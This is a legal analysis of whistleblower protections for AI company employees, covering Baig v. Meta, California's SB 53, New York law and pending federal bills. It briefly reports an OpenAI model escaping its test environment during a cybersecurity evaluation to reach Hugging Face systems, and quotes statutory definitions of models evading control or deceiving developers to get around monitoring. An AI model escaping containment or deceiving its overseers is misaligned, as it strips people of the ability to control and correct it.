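Investors have also sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over what it said about harm to users. In *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), the judge dismissed part of the case. Claims about Meta's statements on how Instagram affects young people survived, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). In February 2026 another judge let investors pursue some claims arising from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026)). Both judges treated statements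 about users' safety or privacy as a possible basis for securities fraud claims, though neither found that Meta had lied.

A company can make an inaccurate statement about safety without committing fraud. Courts usually dismiss vague assurances such as "safety is our priority" because no sensible investor relies on them. A promise to run a particular test is specific enough, but it was honest if the company meant to run the test when it published its framework, even if it dropped the test a year later under pressure to release. The engineer would have a better case if the company kept repeating the promise to investors after deciding to skip the test.

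### Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig's case shows how hard it can be to fit a technical complaint into the six categories. Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 to 2025. He calls himself WhatsApp's former head of security, but Meta says he was a software engineering manager.

*Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises Baig's original complaint. According to the complaint, Baig discovered the main problem soon after he arrived, when a simulated attack showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. Some of the data fell under a 2020 privacy order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* notes that Facebook had accepted tighter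 privacy rules and paid a $5 billion penalty.

Baig says that in October 2022 he told senior leaders about six failures:

- WhatsApp had no full list of the user data it collected.
- It had no full list of the systems that stored the data.
- About 1,500 engineers had access without a business reason.
- Nobody monitored that access.
- WhatsApp had no round-the-clock team to detect breaches.
- Attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day.

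He also warned that WhatsApp had only 10 security engineers, when companies of its size usually had around 200, according to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*. He alleges that his supervisor first criticised his performance three days after he initially raised his concerns, and later called one of his security reports "the worst doc I have seen in my life".

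In January 2024 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and to its general counsel, accusing the company's central security team of falsifying reports. That November he complained to the SEC that Meta had failed to inform investors about serious cybersecurity risks, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the complaint. Meta told him in February 2025 that he would lose his job for poor performance, and he left in April. Meta denies retaliating against him.

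Baig first took his retaliation complaint to the Labor Department, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, and the department dismissed it. In a letter that Meta gave to CyberScoop, OSHA wrote that his reports "likely" did not meet the statute's test of an objectively reasonable belief. It also saw no link between the reports and his treatment, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance.

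He sued in September 2025. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case because it did not adequately allege that he had reported anything on the Sarbanes-Oxley list. She found too little to show that he had reported violations of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and no facts to support the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Much of what he had reported concerned the privacy order, which Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) put at the centre of the case. Breach of an FTC order is not one of the six categories.

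Baig had also argued that weak security was a failure of internal controls. Federal securities law requires listed companies to keep internal accounting controls, which help ensure that financial records are accurate and that nobody uses company assets without permission. Beeler found that Baig's cybersecurity reports did not relate to those controls, according to Law360's case summary, *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

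A federal judge in New York had drawn a similar line in 2024, in the SEC's lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds. He rejected the SEC's theory that poor cybersecurity broke the rule on accounting controls. But he let the agency pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that described its security practices as much better than the SEC said they were. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The ruling still suggests that a worker in Baig's position who reports that 1,500 engineers can copy user data is reporting only bad security. To report possible fraud, the worker would also have to say that the company tells investors it restricts access.

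Adding a legal label to a complaint is not enough. Baig alleged that he had told senior leaders in 2022 that the failures "potentially constituted securities fraud", and the judge still wanted facts to support this. If the label were enough, any complaint about a costly problem at a listed company would qualify, because any costly problem can affect the share price. The requirement may still seem harsh on a security specialist, who knows how the systems work but may never have read what his employer tells investors.

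Baig's complaint to the SEC was closer to what the statute covers, because it was about what Meta had failed to tell investors. But he filed it in November 2024, so it could have led only to what happened afterwards, including his dismissal, and not to the poor ratings he says he received in 2022.

The March ruling allowed Baig to amend his complaint, and by October 2026 he was on his fourth version. Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, the company argued that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected and still had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected activity.

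### Section 1102.5 and the search for a law

Baig's reports about the FTC order would have fitted California's section 1102.5 much better, because it covers reports of violations beyond fraud and securities rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act allows civil penalties against a company that violates a final FTC order, so a worker who reports such a violation is reporting a breach of a federal statute. The law firm Proskauer wrote about a section 1102.5 case that California courts "construe protected activity rather broadly". The worker in that case still lost, because his employer had a long record of his poor performance.

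The section also protects a worker who refuses to take part in illegal activity. If a manager told an engineer to sign a form falsely stating to a government customer that a test had taken place, the engineer could refuse and be protected even if she had reported nothing.

The hard part for AI staff is finding a law the company may be breaking. For complaints about safety promises, the most useful law is probably section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has often applied this policy to broken promises about technology. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of deceiving users by telling them their messages disappeared, when recipients had simple ways to keep them.

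A developer that publishes a promise to test its models and then skips a test has arguably done something similar. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim matters to consumers, although the developer could argue that this one did not, because people who use a chatbot to write emails do not choose it for its biological-weapons testing. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but this does not affect the engineer, because section 1102.5 requires only that she report a violation.

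In October 2026 the FTC also confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law, but they would help an engineer answer the argument that nobody could reasonably connect AI safety with consumer protection.

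State consumer law offers another route, since California has its own bans on false advertising and unfair business practices. State attorneys general have sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, accusing it of deception, unfairness and violations of children's privacy law.

Other complaints connect to a law through the way people use the model:

- **Product safety.** Makers of consumer products must tell a federal regulator about defects that could create a substantial hazard. A toy with a chatbot inside is clearly a consumer product, while a chatbot on a website may not be. Car makers have a whistleblower law of their own, which protects employees who tell their employer about a vehicle defect. An engineer who warns that a driving model fails to recognise pedestrians at night could use it.
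- **Discrimination.** If a model that screens job applications rejects older people more often, the employer using it may be breaking federal and state discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could also pursue claims against the company that supplied the software.
- **Privacy.** A worker may discover that a company trained a model on children's data without the consent that federal law requires, or kept data that a privacy order told it to delete.

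The California Supreme Court considered a very similar complaint in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and told his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He never contacted the government. After he lost his job, he sued for dismissal in violation of public policy, a claim that in California must rest on an existing legal provision. The court let him rely on federal aviation safety regulations.

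Green would have found it much harder to name a regulation if he had inspected AI models. A company's internal policy is not a law, so a complaint that the company ignored its own testing guidelines does not qualify unless a statute makes the guidelines binding or treats the broken promise as deception. The law also has to forbid what the company itself is doing. Laws against making biological weapons, for example, do not necessarily prohibit a company from releasing a model that might help someone make them.

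### New York's danger standard

New York Labor Law section 740 protects a worker who tells a supervisor about a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before the 2022 amendment, the worker usually had to show an actual violation that also created such a danger.

Illinois uses nearly the same wording for all employees in the state, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and so does the federal law that protects civil servants. The civil service cases give some idea of what "substantial and specific" means, although New York judges do not have to follow them. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, head of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep people safe, and gave examples including a highway where accidents had increased. A federal appeals court held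 in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers's complaint was specific because she could point to a particular road, while a vague worry about possible future harm would fail.

This test is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risks. The chance that any one release will lead to a biological attack may be very small, and years could pass before someone misused the model, but an attack could kill a great many people. Judges have no rule for how much weight to give severity when the probability is low and experts disagree about it. A worker who can describe a particular ability of the model, the people who could misuse it and a release date has a better chance of protection than one who says that AI development in general is reckless.

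A federal statute that AI staff could easily overlook, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, protects employees of companies with federal contracts who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar statute covers defence contractors. Several leading AI developers have sold their models to the federal government. Section 4712 covers internal reports only if they are made to a manager or other employee responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A developer would probably argue that the danger must relate to its government contract. The worker has a good answer, because the text expressly requires that connection for violations of law but not for dangers.

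### Workplace hazards and group complaints

Two other federal laws protect complaints about the workplace, but they were not written to protect public safety, and they help only a few AI workers.

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids retaliation for complaints about health and safety at work. Labor Department rules extend this protection to good-faith complaints made to an employer, but not to complaints "touching only upon general public safety and health". A biologist who handles live bacteria to check whether a model's instructions work could use the section if she complained about poor ventilation in her laboratory, as could a technician who complained about data-centre wiring he thinks is unsafe. An engineer who fears what strangers will do with a model could not, because the danger lies outside the workplace.

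The section is also weak because a worker has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and only the department can sue her employer under it. California's workplace safety law lets workers sue their employers themselves.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they do not belong to a union and are not reporting a crime or a danger. It protects two evaluators who jointly object to working through the night to meet a release date, and colleagues who together ask for less restrictive nondisclosure agreements. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so it would not protect a team leader with the power to hire and fire.

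This act usually doesn't protect complaints made on behalf of outsiders either. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline because their nursing home was too hot for its residents. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held that the call was not protected because it concerned the residents' welfare rather than the nurses' own working conditions. AI staff who jointly warn that a model could harm the public would face the same objection. Their case would be stronger if they also complained about something that affected them at work, such as pressure to approve tests they had no time to run.

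### The email with and without the promise

The engineer's email refers to a test that "our published framework promises". Suppose instead the company had promised no test and she had written only: "We are releasing on Friday without a biological-weapons test. I think this is dangerous." The table compares the two emails only by what they complain about, on the assumption that each law covers her and her employer.

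| Law | With the published promise | With no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Weak: she mentions no deceived investor or customer | Almost certainly outside the six categories |
| California section 1102.5 | Strong: the broken promise may violate state and federal law | Weak, unless another law requires the test |
| New York section 740 | Protected as a possible violation, and arguably as a danger | Arguable, as a danger only |
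| Federal contractor law | Arguable, as a danger | Arguable, as a danger |
| OSH Act section 11(c) | Outside: no workplace hazard | Outside |
| National Labor Relations Act | Outside: she acted alone and not about working conditions | Outside |

In California, her protection depends mostly on the complaint's reference to the framework. With that reference, she is reporting that the company is breaking a public commitment, which may be deceptive under the FTC Act, and not just disagreeing about testing. SB 53 strengthens her claim because it requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Her opinion that the release is dangerous adds little under section 1102.5, which has no category for danger.

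In New York the second sentence matters much more. The company would argue that a missing test is not itself a danger, because nobody knows whether the model can help someone make a weapon. That argument is weaker if the previous model came close to the company's danger threshold, or if the new one is much better at biology. The engineer probably knows such facts, but neither version of her email mentions them.

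If the company had made the promise but she left it out of her email, the release would still break the same laws, and the manager might well know about the framework. But she would find it harder to prove that she had a broken commitment in mind when she wrote, and the company could say that it took her message for a technical disagreement.

Even the original email probably isn't enough for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The engineer could argue that investors read published frameworks and that the release would make this one misleading, but Baig's case suggests that a judge would want a clearer connection to fraud. The engineer could make that connection by adding one sentence, if it were true: "We told investors last month that every model takes this test before release."

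## Laws written for AI workers: SB 53 and the federal proposals

Under California's general whistleblower law, the engineer's best argument was that a broken safety promise may deceive consumers. SB 53 gives her a more direct one, because it requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the developer has broken no law. Members of Congress have been proposing nationwide protections for AI workers since May 2025, but Congress has enacted none.

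### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The list is probably longer now. The revenue test for large developers includes affiliates, so xAI almost certainly counts as large now that it belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic published a compliance framework under the act in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

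Most developers do not reveal how much computing power they use, so an engineer at one of these companies may not know for sure whether the act protects her until she sues and can demand the figures.

### Reports of a catastrophic danger

SB 53's main whistleblower rule is Labor Code section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full. It protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to name a law.

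"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition in section 1107, also on FindLaw. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

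- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government and from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

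Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. If criminals direct a model to attack hospital computers, the attack is not on the list because a human is in charge, even if many patients die. A chatbot that encourages self-harm among thousands of users over several years is not on the list either, and the deaths would not come from a single incident.

A recent dismissal at OpenAI illustrates the limit. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, and she denies the accusation behind it. Whatever the reason, concerns about child safety would not normally count as a report of catastrophic risk.

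The same article mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had predicted this could have cited a listed event, since the model evaded its developer's control. But she would also have needed reason to think the escape could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

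LawAI criticises that threshold because it seems to leave out a danger that could kill 49 people, whereas New York's law can cover a serious danger to one person. It also worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. However, an employee does not have to show that 50 deaths are likely. The threshold concerns how much harm an incident could do, and the definition sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material".

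### Reports that the developer broke SB 53

Section 1107.1 also protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has violated the act's safety rules, which are in Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code. These rules require developers to do the following, among other things:

- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.
- All frontier developers must publish a report on a new model before they release it or when they do.
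- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them.

Under the first duty, a large developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it violates a California statute, so the engineer who emails her manager about the skipped test is now reporting a violation of law.

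This protection extends beyond safety staff. Section 1107.1(j) preserves employees' rights under section 1102.5 and specifically mentions employees who are not covered employees and who report violations of SB 53. The salesperson who notices that a biological-weapons test is missing therefore has a claim if she reports the broken promise, but she has the same problem as before if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

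The act gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because employees have less to report if a framework promises only "appropriate testing" than if it lists particular tests. Developers must still describe how they assess catastrophic risks.

The company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. It might therefore claim that it dropped the test on Thursday and was free to release the model on Friday. The engineer would have a good answer if nobody had told her about the change, because her belief only has to be reasonable and the framework on the company's website still included the test.

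### The example email under SB 53

The engineer is a covered employee, and she wrote to her manager. Both routes are open to her if her employer is a large frontier developer.

It is debatable whether her email counts as a report of danger. A biological attack could easily kill more than 50 people, and expert-level help with one is on the list. But she reports only that a test is missing. The company would reply that nobody knows whether the model gives expert-level help, and that it may only repeat what is already in textbooks, which the definition excludes. If an earlier version had given her laboratory advice that she could not find elsewhere, a sentence saying so would make her report much stronger.

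The email is a strong report of a violation because she names a published commitment, says that the company is about to break it and gives the date. The company might object that nothing had happened yet when she wrote. The sections use the past and present tense, covering a developer that "has violated" the chapter or information that discloses a violation. She could respond that deciding to release without the test was already a failure to implement the framework, and a court would probably be reluctant to protect her if she wrote on Saturday but not if she wrote on Wednesday. Still, it would be safer for her to add that the decision itself breaks the framework.

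If her employer were a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the act would not require it to have a framework. She would then have to rely on the protection for reporting danger, or on the consumer-law argument that section 1102.5 already allowed.

### Who can receive the report

Section 1107.1 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also protects reports to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem, but only if that colleague is also a covered employee. An in-house employment lawyer, for example, may have the power to investigate a complaint without being responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 might not protect an engineer who reported a danger to that lawyer, and section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had also reported a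 violation.

The act protects reports to fewer outside recipients than section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. A covered employee can report a violation to the Office of Emergency Services under section 1102.5, but the act does not list that office as a recipient for reports of danger, even though developers must send it their incident reports. The act does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, however urgent the danger. LawAI also points out that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

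Reporting a danger to the attorney general may also achieve little if the developer has broken no law. The attorney general has no clear power to intervene in that case, while a manager can at least postpone the release.

### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give its covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the act. It must send the person who made a report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

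The quarterly rule may be the most useful part for someone who worries about a model and not only about her job, because a manager who wants to bury a complaint knows that the board will see it within three months. That is too late for a release on Friday, so the engineer would still do better to write to someone who can stop it.

An employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a violation, but to sue for retaliation under section 1107.1 she needs "reasonable cause" for her belief, which is a stricter standard. Suppose an engineer hears a rumour that someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. She sincerely believes it and reports it anonymously without checking. The company works out who she is and fires her. She used the channel as the act allows, but she may have no claim under that section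 because she had no reasonable basis for her belief.

Both standards are defensible. A company wants to hear rumours early, when it can check them easily, while a court should not have to hold a trial over every one. But employees will assume that an official channel is safe to use. The legislature could make it safe by forbidding retaliation for any good-faith use of the channel, without changing the standard for other reports.

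LawAI warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only a small safety team has access to the reporting channel. The act does not expressly forbid companies to try. LawAI thinks section 1102.5 protects any employee who uses the channel to report a violation, because the people who run it have authority to discover violations, but the act does not require a company to open the channel to all employees.

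### Criticisms of SB 53

The definition of "covered employee" is unclear at the edges. It depends on who is responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death, injury or property damage or loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
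- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading covers only the team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. The uncertainty affects only reports of danger, since any employee can report a violation.

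Protecting only specialists' reports of danger makes some sense, because specialists are best placed to judge the risk. But a software engineer outside the safety team may be the first to see that a model is evading its monitoring, and she would have to pass the information to someone who is covered or find a law that the company has broken.

Excluding contractors is harder to defend, because the usual worry about lawsuits from people who don't understand the technology hardly applies to outside red-teamers and evaluators.

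Critics also consider the fines too small to change a large developer's behaviour. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. A $10,000 fine is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The employee's own lawsuit is the more serious threat to the company. She can recover legal fees, and once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the law was violated, and in deciding on a temporary order it must consider how the punishment may deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order.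 For an engineer who wants to keep working on the model, returning to work within weeks could matter more than a large award several years later.

Under the act, a frontier developer also may not have a policy or agreement that prevents covered employees from making these reports, or require them to sign a contract that blocks a report protected by section 1102.5. An employee who has signed a broad nondisclosure agreement can therefore cite the statute if the company says she had to keep quiet.

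### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and appears to have no whistleblower rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared a federal proposal with the state laws in June 2026, identified whistleblower protections in California's act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, but described none in New York's.

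New York workers need such rules less, because Labor Law section 740 already protects reports of both violations and dangers. The RAISE Act should still help them, because it requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and employees can report violations of those requirements under section 740.

Like SB 53, the Illinois bill would require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous reporting channel. By June, the legislature had passed the bill and it was awaiting the governor's signature.

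### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Engineers in Seattle or Austin cannot rely on SB 53, because California's Labor Code governs only employment under California law. The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 3460. The Senate version, S. 1792, has the same wording. Its original sponsors were three Republicans, including Chuck Grassley, and three Democrats.

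The bill protects workers who report a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It also protects reports of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, and reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The worker only has to reasonably believe that her report fits one of these categories.

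The danger standard has no minimum number of deaths and no list of qualifying catastrophes, so the child safety concerns at OpenAI could qualify if the danger was specific enough. The security provision would protect an engineer who warns that any employee could copy a model's weights onto a laptop, even if no theft has occurred and she cannot show that one would injure anyone.

The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and congressional committees. It also covers internal reports to a supervisor or to anyone else working for the employer whom the worker "reasonably believes" can investigate, discover or end the misconduct, or otherwise address it. This is more forgiving than Sarbanes-Oxley. If an engineer warns the person who appears to control the testing schedule, she is still protected even if that person turns out to have no power to act on the warning.

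The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, including a freelance red-teamer whom the developer pays directly. It treats anyone who pays the worker for her work as an employer, so it protects a researcher at an outside testing firm only against that firm. If the developer responded to her warning by cutting off her access to its models, she would have no claim against the developer.

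A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, she has to complain to the Department of Labor before she can take the case to federal court.

The bill gives a worker up to six years from the retaliation to go to court, the same as Dodd-Frank. But she must file with the department first, and the bill takes the procedure for that step from an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own deadline of 180 days. Unless Congress adds a filing deadline to this bill too, a worker who relies on the six-year deadline could lose her claim by filing with the department too late.

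**Arbitration.** A worker cannot waive these rights by contract, and an employer cannot use a contract to force her into private arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief. Only Congress can reliably give AI workers this protection, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state bans on forced arbitration. A Californian with a claim under SB 53 may therefore still have to arbitrate it if she signed an arbitration agreement.

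The example email would have a fairly good chance of protection under this bill, because the engineer warns of a danger and describes an inadequate response to it, a release without the test. The broken promise would help her less than in California, because the bill covers violations of federal law, and the duty to follow a published framework comes from a state statute. She could still argue that the broken promise is a deceptive practice under the FTC Act.

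### Proposals to strengthen the bill

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but recommend many changes. They wrote the paper for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

Gitau and colleagues object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to address both whether a danger exists and whether the company's response was good enough, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company could cite almost any action, such as a meeting or a new committee, as its response. They would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal civil servants does.

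They overstate the burden somewhat, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase makes a first warning harder to protect. An engineer who discovers a danger on Monday and tells her manager the same day cannot easily claim that the company has failed to respond to it, because nobody else knew about it. If she repeats the warning on Thursday after hearing nothing, she has a much better case. It makes little sense to protect the second warning better than the first, and deleting the phrase would solve this.

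The proposed changes would also give federal protection to workers who report violations of state AI laws. Without this, an engineer who reports that her company has broken SB 53 would get federal protection only if she could also point to a federal violation or a danger. A worker in Texas who reports that her employer is violating California's rules might have no useful protection at all.

Several other changes concern people whom the bill leaves out or protects too late:

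| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators have no claim against the developer | Cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| The bill does not protect a worker who refuses an illegal order or helps a colleague report | Protect both |
| A foreign worker may lose her visa along with her job | Treat withdrawal of a visa petition because of a report as retaliation, and allow her to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continues |
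| A worker may wait years for a remedy | Allow temporary court orders, as California does |
| A nondisclosure agreement may frighten workers even if it is unenforceable | Ban agreements and threats that discourage protected reports |
| Retaliation is hard to prove | Presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise |
| A worker who goes to the press has no protection | Protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

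The proposal to cover evaluators would fill the most obvious gap, since a researcher at a testing firm may be the one who sees that a developer has published only its good results. Congress has extended whistleblower laws in this way before, for example to employees of federal contractors.

Gitau and colleagues would state expressly that back pay includes equity, because AI companies pay people partly in equity. The median pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If an engineer lost a year's pay, half of it equity, and a court counted only cash as back pay, double back pay would come to $557,000. That is exactly what she lost, and it would cost the company nothing extra. If 57 percent of her pay was equity, she would get about $479,000 and be worse off than if she had kept quiet. The bill also allows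 compensation for other losses, which might include equity, but courts disagree about such claims. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

They would fine organisations up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum fine. Individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger.

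The large fine seems easier to justify than the prison sentences. It would make retaliation expensive for the company, which usually gains the most from silence. Under the criminal provision, a manager who dismisses a difficult employee could face prosecution over a disputed motive, and some managers might avoid dismissing anyone who had ever mentioned a risk. Gitau and colleagues expect the provision to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions.

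### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections in SA 6115, an amendment to the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of that bill almost every year, so supporters of smaller measures often try to attach them to it. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

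They also praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered contractors. The amendment was still a proposal when they wrote on 20 August, and it can become law only if the final defence act includes it.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two other federal proposals would regulate frontier developers directly and limit what states can do. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 113 would forbid retaliation against employees and independent contractors and offer reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

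The draft protects far fewer reports than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft covers only violations of federal law or regulations related to AI, so a worker who reports a danger that breaks no federal law would not be protected. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the office of the sponsor, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, claimed that the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to national standards. That is true for contractors, whom SB 53 excludes, but not for reports of catastrophic danger. Future of Privacy Forum notes that California and Illinois also go further than the draft by requiring an anonymous channel and clear notice of employees' rights.

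On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce in confidence. An employee could presumably use this provision, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for doing so.

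| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a danger when no federal law is broken | Protected, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected | No whistleblower rules |
| Contractors | Protected | Protected | No whistleblower rules |
| Duty to follow a published safety framework | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
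| State laws it would block | None | For three years, laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Latest known stage | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Limits on state law are also politically difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although both newer proposals are much narrower than that ban.

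### What a federal override would do to the email

Neither proposal would block section 1102.5, because both exempt general laws that do not single out AI. Section 1107.1 is less certain to survive, since it applies only to AI developers. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an employee could argue that a rule about how a company treats its staff does not regulate the development of a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, she could argue that protecting a worker is different from requiring a developer to publish or report something. Both arguments seem good, but she would have to win in court before she could rely on California's protection for reports of catastrophic danger.

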